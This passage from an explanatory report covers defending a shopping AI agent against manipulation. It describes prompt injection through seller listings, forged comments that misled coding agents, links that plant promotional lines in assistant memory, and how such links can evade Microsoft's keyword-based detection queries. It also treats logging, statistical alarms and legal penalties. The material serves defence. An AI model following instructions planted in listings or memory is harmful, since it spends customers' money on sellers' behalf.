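Even a correctly enforced cap doesn't prevent small thefts. If a kettle costs $34 and the cap is $40, an attacker can take $6 without exceeding the cap. Across 10,000 such purchases a month, the loss could reach $60,000. The $3 licence fee in the scam that Zscaler found would also fit under the cap. A limit on payees would block that fee unless the fraudster was also the seller. The operator can also have the customer approve the exact total once the agent has chosen a kettle, but the customer then has to be present.

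### What the customer sees before approving

A useful confirmation shows the item, the seller and the total price, taken directly from the order. If the agent writes the confirmation, it can repeat whatever misled it. In tests reported in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, coding agents accepted a forged comment as the work of a project's maintainer. The agents asked for approval before running the attacker's command, but their explanation also attributed the comment to the maintainer. The researchers think a user would probably approve, though they didn't test this on people.

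People also stop reading approval requests when nearly all of them are fine. At the rates used earlier for fake deals, 74 of the shopping agent's 10,000 monthly purchases would be fake deals, about one in 135. A customer who confirms two purchases a month would see a fake about once in five and a half years. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals that users click through may create an "illusion of oversight".

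The operator can make confirmations more useful by asking for them only when a check finds something odd, such as a very low price or a new seller. If the price check flagged all 74 fakes and 74 genuine bargains, half of the questions would be about a fake, and customers would have more reason to read them. The wrapper should ask these questions automatically, because the models in Manic's test rarely asked even when they had doubts.

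### What the agent may remember

Saving only what the user asks the agent to save, the rule from *Hidden in Memory*, doesn't stop "Summarize with AI" links. The operator can add three controls:

- Restrict memory to a form with fields such as kitchen colours, usual budget and delivery address.
- Store the source and date of each entry, and delete entries that the customer hasn't confirmed after a set time.
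- Keep sellers' text out of any memory that the agent shares between customers.

A form has no field for marketing copy, but a field for favourite brands could still contain a planted name, so the customer should confirm such entries on a separate screen. The form also omits useful details, such as a customer's complaint that the last kettle leaked.

Tests of memory controls are somewhat encouraging. The filter that Seo and colleagues built caught most planted entries. *AgentSys* describes a design that manages what an agent keeps in memory as it works, and reports that attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 0.78 percent of the time with GPT-4o-mini, while the agent completed 64.36 percent of ordinary tasks, about the same as with no defence. However, AgentDojo tests one task at a time, so the result doesn't show how well the design would resist an entry planted months earlier.

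### Checking a selling agent's claims

A firm can stop its selling agent from publishing false claims by comparing each draft with its product records. A model first lists every factual claim in the draft, and ordinary software then looks up each one. The software publishes the listing only if the records support every claim. For the 1.2-litre kettle, the software would reject a claimed capacity of 1.7 litres. It would also reject an automatic shut-off copied from a rival's listing, unless the records listed one. The same check would have caught the silicone that a trained model invented for a watch case in El and Zou's experiment.

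The comparison is reliable only if the model finds every claim. The disagreement rate for Amazon listings in the Toolflation check was 3 percent. If two models disagreed on claims at that rate, and each disagreement was independent of the others, a listing with ten claims would have about a 26 percent chance of at least one disagreement. The firm could publish the listings on which both models agree and have a person review the rest.

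Some claims have no matching record. Checking "best-seller" requires current sales figures, and "professional grade" may not mean anything specific enough to check. The software will also approve a false claim if the record contains the same error. If the selling agent negotiates, the firm has to check each message before sending it, which slows the conversation. The firm should also give control of the check to someone whose pay doesn't depend on sales, because rejecting a claim might lose a sale.

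### Which defence limits which attack

| Defence | Attacks it limits | Cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed answers | Planted instructions, and persuasive wording if the form asks only for facts | 1.05 to 1.84 times the running cost in one test, and lost detail | False values of the right type |
| Steps fixed in advance (CaMeL) | Instructions that add or change actions | More than half of ordinary tasks in one rival's test | False values, which a simple program may trust completely |
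| Verified seller identity | Cloned shops and impostors | Keeping an independent list of shops | Verified sellers who lie |
| Ratings from the marketplace's database | Forged ratings in listings | A direct connection to the marketplace | Paid reviews |
| Comparison with a known source | Fake sites and false specifications | Collecting and updating records | Unbranded products and new shops |
| Price checks | Deals that are too good to be true | Some genuine bargains | Fakes at believable prices |
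| Random listing order | Paid or manipulated positions | Very little | The agent still favours whichever listing comes first |
| Spending caps and payee limits | Large thefts and payments to strangers | Some legitimate purchases blocked | Small thefts, and the wrong product at an allowed price |
| Signed mandates | Changes to an order after approval | New payment software for every party | Manipulation before the customer signs |
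| Confirmation of item and price | Unwanted or unusual purchases | The customer's time | Customers who approve without reading |
| Memory controls | Planted preferences and promotional text | Useful details the agent can't save | False entries that fit an allowed field |
| Claim checking | False claims by the firm's own selling agent | Accurate records and slower publication | Vague claims, and errors in the records |

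## Detecting and penalising manipulation after launch

Some manipulation will get past the shopping agent's defences. To find it later, the operator needs records made at the time of each purchase, because a seller can edit or remove a listing within hours.

### What to record

For each purchase, the operator should save:

- the listings exactly as the model received them, with their sources and order, and the versions of the model and its instructions
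- every memory entry in the prompt, with its date and origin, such as a typed request, a link or a document
- the product, price and seller the agent chose, and the nine listings it passed over
- any later return, refund or complaint, with the customer's reason

Refunds and complaints reveal when a kettle never arrives or holds less than promised, though often weeks later. They seldom reveal slanted wording, which may show up only as a change in how often each seller wins the sale.

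### Searching for memory links

Microsoft published three search queries to help companies find the promotional links that write to an assistant's memory. The first covers links in email, the second links in Teams messages, and the third links that employees clicked. Each query works the same way:

1. It selects links whose address contains the name of an assistant or its maker, such as Copilot, Claude or OpenAI.
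2. It extracts the prompt stored in the address and decodes it into ordinary text.
3. It flags the link if the prompt contains "remember", "memory", "trusted", "authoritative", "future", "citation" or "cite".

The third query shows who may have triggered a prompt, but it works only for companies that have turned on Microsoft's Safe Links feature. None of the queries shows whether the assistant saved anything, so someone has to check its memory. Copilot users can view and delete saved entries in their settings. The queries search one week of traffic by default and 30 days at most, but a planted entry may be much older.

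The email and Teams queries can't detect a "Summarize with AI" button on a website. Microsoft suggests running similar searches on web traffic logs and browser history. Those searches would still miss prompts that users paste in themselves and instructions hidden in documents, because neither involves a link.

An attacker can also avoid the keywords. Microsoft's fictional example of a planted line calls a company "the best cloud infrastructure provider to recommend", which contains none of the seven keywords. Microsoft warns users about prompts containing "always" or "from now on", but the queries don't search for either phrase. They would flag a harmless link with a prompt about the future of electric cars.

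The shopping agent's operator has an advantage because every link that opens the agent passes through its servers, so the operator can save all the pre-filled prompts and compare them with the memory entries that follow. If the same sentence praising a kettle maker appears in 50 customers' memories, it probably came from a common source, whatever its wording.

### An alarm on sellers' shares

Suppose a seller's product appears on 1,000 shelves in a day, and the operator expects it to win 10 percent of the purchases. If the purchases are independent, the standard error of that share is

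√(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095

or 0.95 percentage points. If the seller wins 13 percent, it is about 3.2 standard errors above expectation. The usual normal approximation puts the chance of a result that high at about 0.0008. An operator watching 1,000 such sellers would therefore get nearly one false alarm a day by chance alone. The exact binomial calculation gives slightly more, about 1.3.

Those numbers are for an agent that makes 100,000 purchases a day. The shopping agent makes 10,000 purchases a month, enough for only 100 sellers to appear on 1,000 shelves each, so a monthly check would produce a false alarm about every seven or eight months.

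The large operator could wait to investigate a seller until the alarm goes off two days running, which would happen by chance only about once in 18 months. But a real price cut would also set it off twice, so the operator needs to check for that and other ordinary causes, such as a better rating, a higher place in the list, a rival out of stock or a new version of the model.

If none of these explains the rise, the operator can rerun the saved shelves with the seller's old listing text and everything else unchanged. A drop back to 10 percent would show that the new text caused the rise. The seller may still have done nothing wrong, so the operator should also change the fact behind the new wording and test the wording again, as described earlier.

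A few reruns won't be enough to detect a three-point rise. Search Engine Journal's *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* describes a voluntary Chinese standard, published in September 2026, that requires at least 30 runs for each reported measure of a brand's visibility in AI answers. With 30 runs, a share of 10 percent has a standard error of about 5.5 points, nearly twice the rise the operator is investigating. The operator would need about 1,800 reruns of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 10 and 13 percent.

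The alarm is also slow to detect small changes. For the kettle seller on 400 shelves a month, a rise from 10 to 12 percent would typically take more than five months to reach 3.2 standard errors. If all ten sellers adopt the same trick, their shares may hardly move. The alarm would miss a seller that has manipulated the agent from the start too, because its expected share already includes the effect. The operator should also watch for sudden falls, since a seller may have planted an instruction that harms a competitor.

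### Responding to a confirmed case

Suppose the operator discovers that a link has planted a line praising a kettle maker in some customers' memories. It should respond in this order:

1. **Stop the affected action.** The agent stops buying kettles automatically for those customers and asks them to approve each one.
2. **Remove the poisoned memory.** The operator keeps a copy as evidence, then deletes the line and anything the agent derived from it.
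3. **Identify the affected purchases.** The operator searches its records for kettle purchases made while the line was in the prompt.
4. **Compensate the customers.** It tells them what happened and offers a refund.
5. **Add the case to the tests.** It includes reworded versions, so that an agent can't pass by recognising one sentence.
6. **Revise the threat model.** It adds the link as a route into memory, and the kettle maker's marketing department as a party that may use it.

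The operator may not be able to identify which purchases a planted line changed. In the earlier example, the seller made about 4 sales a month with the line and would have made 0.4 without it. Over three months that is 12 sales, of which about one would have happened anyway. Refunding all 12 customers at $40 each would cost $480, probably less than working out which one to exclude.

Operators can also build tests from other companies' incidents. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents includes Microsoft's discovery, but the machine-written summary in its entry, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, gives the number of companies involved as more than 50. Microsoft counted 31, so operators should check the original report before using an entry.

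### Search and marketplace rules

Microsoft's Bing search engine has an explicit rule against planted instructions. Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines* quotes the original wording, which warned that attempting prompt injection could get a site demoted or removed from Bing's results. Microsoft rewrote the guidelines in early 2026. Search Engine Journal reports that they now have a full section on prompt injection and AI manipulation, and the rule on keyword stuffing covers language designed to trigger citations in AI answers.

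On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its existing spam policies also apply to AI-generated answers in its search engine, according to PPC Land (2026). Google already prohibited hiding text from visitors to manipulate search, for example by using white text on a white background. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from results.

These penalties matter to a shop that depends on search traffic, but they don't affect a seller whose listing the shopping agent reads on a marketplace. Marketplace rules specifically against manipulating AI agents are hard to find. A general ban on false descriptions might not cover a truthful listing with a hidden request to rank it first. The operator could ask the marketplace to prohibit such requests, and use its saved copies of listings as evidence when it reports a seller.

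### Consumer law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. It also enforces a 2024 rule that prohibits writing fake reviews, paying for positive reviews and suppressing negative ones, as Inside Privacy explains. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Keller and Heckman. If a court counted ten fake reviews as ten violations, a seller could owe up to $530,880.

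In December 2025, FTC staff warned ten companies about possible violations of the Consumer Reviews Rule. Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that in May 2026 the Justice Department and the Illinois attorney general filed a complaint under the rule against Premium Home Service.

The UK has banned fake reviews, undisclosed incentivised reviews and misleading star ratings since April 2025, according to A&O Shearman. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can, without going to court, fine a company up to 10 percent of its global turnover and order it to compensate consumers, according to BCLP's *CMA steps up enforcement on fake and misleading reviews* (2026). TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews* reports that the CMA opened its first formal fake-review cases under the new law on 27 March 2026.

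The CMA's power to order compensation is useful when customers' losses are too small to sue over. Geldards' *The CMA means business* reports that StubHub had to refund more than £590,000 to around 50,000 customers, or about £12 each, after leaving ticket fees out of its advertised prices.

British law also requires businesses that publish reviews to prevent fake ones. Cripps' *Fake reviews* (2026) warns that a business could be liable even if it didn't know the reviews were fake. A shopping agent that quotes reviews to customers might count as publishing them, so its operator should get legal advice.

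The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading commercial practices. A 2019 amendment added fake reviews to the list of practices that are always unfair, and member states enforce the rules.

All these laws apply more easily to fake reviews and invented facts than to planted instructions. They protect consumers from being misled, but a consumer never sees a line hidden in a page's code. A regulator would probably have to argue that the seller misled the customer through the agent. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 FTC AI cases since 2024, but they don't settle the question because they concern companies' claims about their own AI products. These cases are more relevant to an operator that advertises its agent as impartial while taking commissions from sellers.

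### Fines for manipulating AI answers

The clearest enforcement against manipulation of AI systems comes from China. In March 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV showed an industry insider generating more than 20 promotional articles about a smart wristband that did not exist. Search Engine Journal reports that at least two AI models then recommended it. Johnson (2026), in *Regulating AI Marketing In China*, writes that most authorities and commentators consider such practices covered by existing laws on advertising, unfair competition and consumer rights.

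In June, regulators in Beijing fined Baifu, a company that sells generative engine optimization, 50,000 yuan (about $7,400). Baifu had invented a 49 percent market share and a 99 percent renewal rate, then spread the figures online to improve its position in AI search results. The Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported the case in *6块荣誉牌匾是假的，“市场占有率49%”也是假的，百付科技被罚5万元并道歉* (2026). The fine also covered six fake award plaques and client success stories that Baifu couldn't prove, so it doesn't show how large a fine the AI manipulation would have drawn by itself.

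A second case, in October, involved AI more directly. Regulators in Shenzhen fined a small company 50,000 yuan after it tested what kinds of content AI models prefer to cite, invented industry ratings and posted them on several social platforms. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the case in *给 AI 植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家 GEO 服务商被市场监管局处以 5 万元罚款*.

The invented figures made both cases easier for regulators. A company that presented true claims in a form that chatbots are more likely to use would be much harder to fine. The fines are also small. At a 1 percent chance of detection, a fine of this size adds only about $74 to an attacker's expected costs.

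Companies that supply the tools may also have to pay. A court in Hangzhou ordered two companies to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan because their AI writing tool mass-produced fake product endorsements, according to People's Daily Online's *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme*. The companies had argued that the tool was neutral. Those endorsements were written for people, but a court could apply similar reasoning to a plug-in built to plant promotional lines in AI assistants' memories.

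### Who bears the loss

When an agent buys the wrong product, the customer usually bears the loss first because the money has already left their account. If a seller falsely claimed that a kettle holds 1.7 litres, the customer can return it and demand a refund. The owner of a cloned shop is unlikely to refund the customer, who would then have to turn to the payment company or the agent's operator. A signed mandate could count against the customer because it shows they authorised a payment of that size. If truthful but slanted wording led the agent to choose a slightly worse kettle, the customer may have no claim against anyone.

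Courts have only begun to decide how much responsibility AI providers have. German media regulators ruled that AI answers from Google and Perplexity are the companies' own content and therefore aren't covered by the EU's liability protection for platforms carrying other people's material. The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law* reports that a Munich court reached a similar conclusion and held Google liable for false claims in AI-generated text, though Google said it would appeal. Neither decision concerned a purchase, but if courts extended the reasoning to shopping agents, an operator whose agent repeated the false capacity to a customer couldn't avoid liability by blaming the seller.

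An operator can settle part of the question itself by promising refunds in its terms. Refunding the 74 fake deals a month from the earlier example, at $10 each, would take $740 of its $10,000 income. If its terms left that loss with customers, the operator would have less reason to look for other fake deals.
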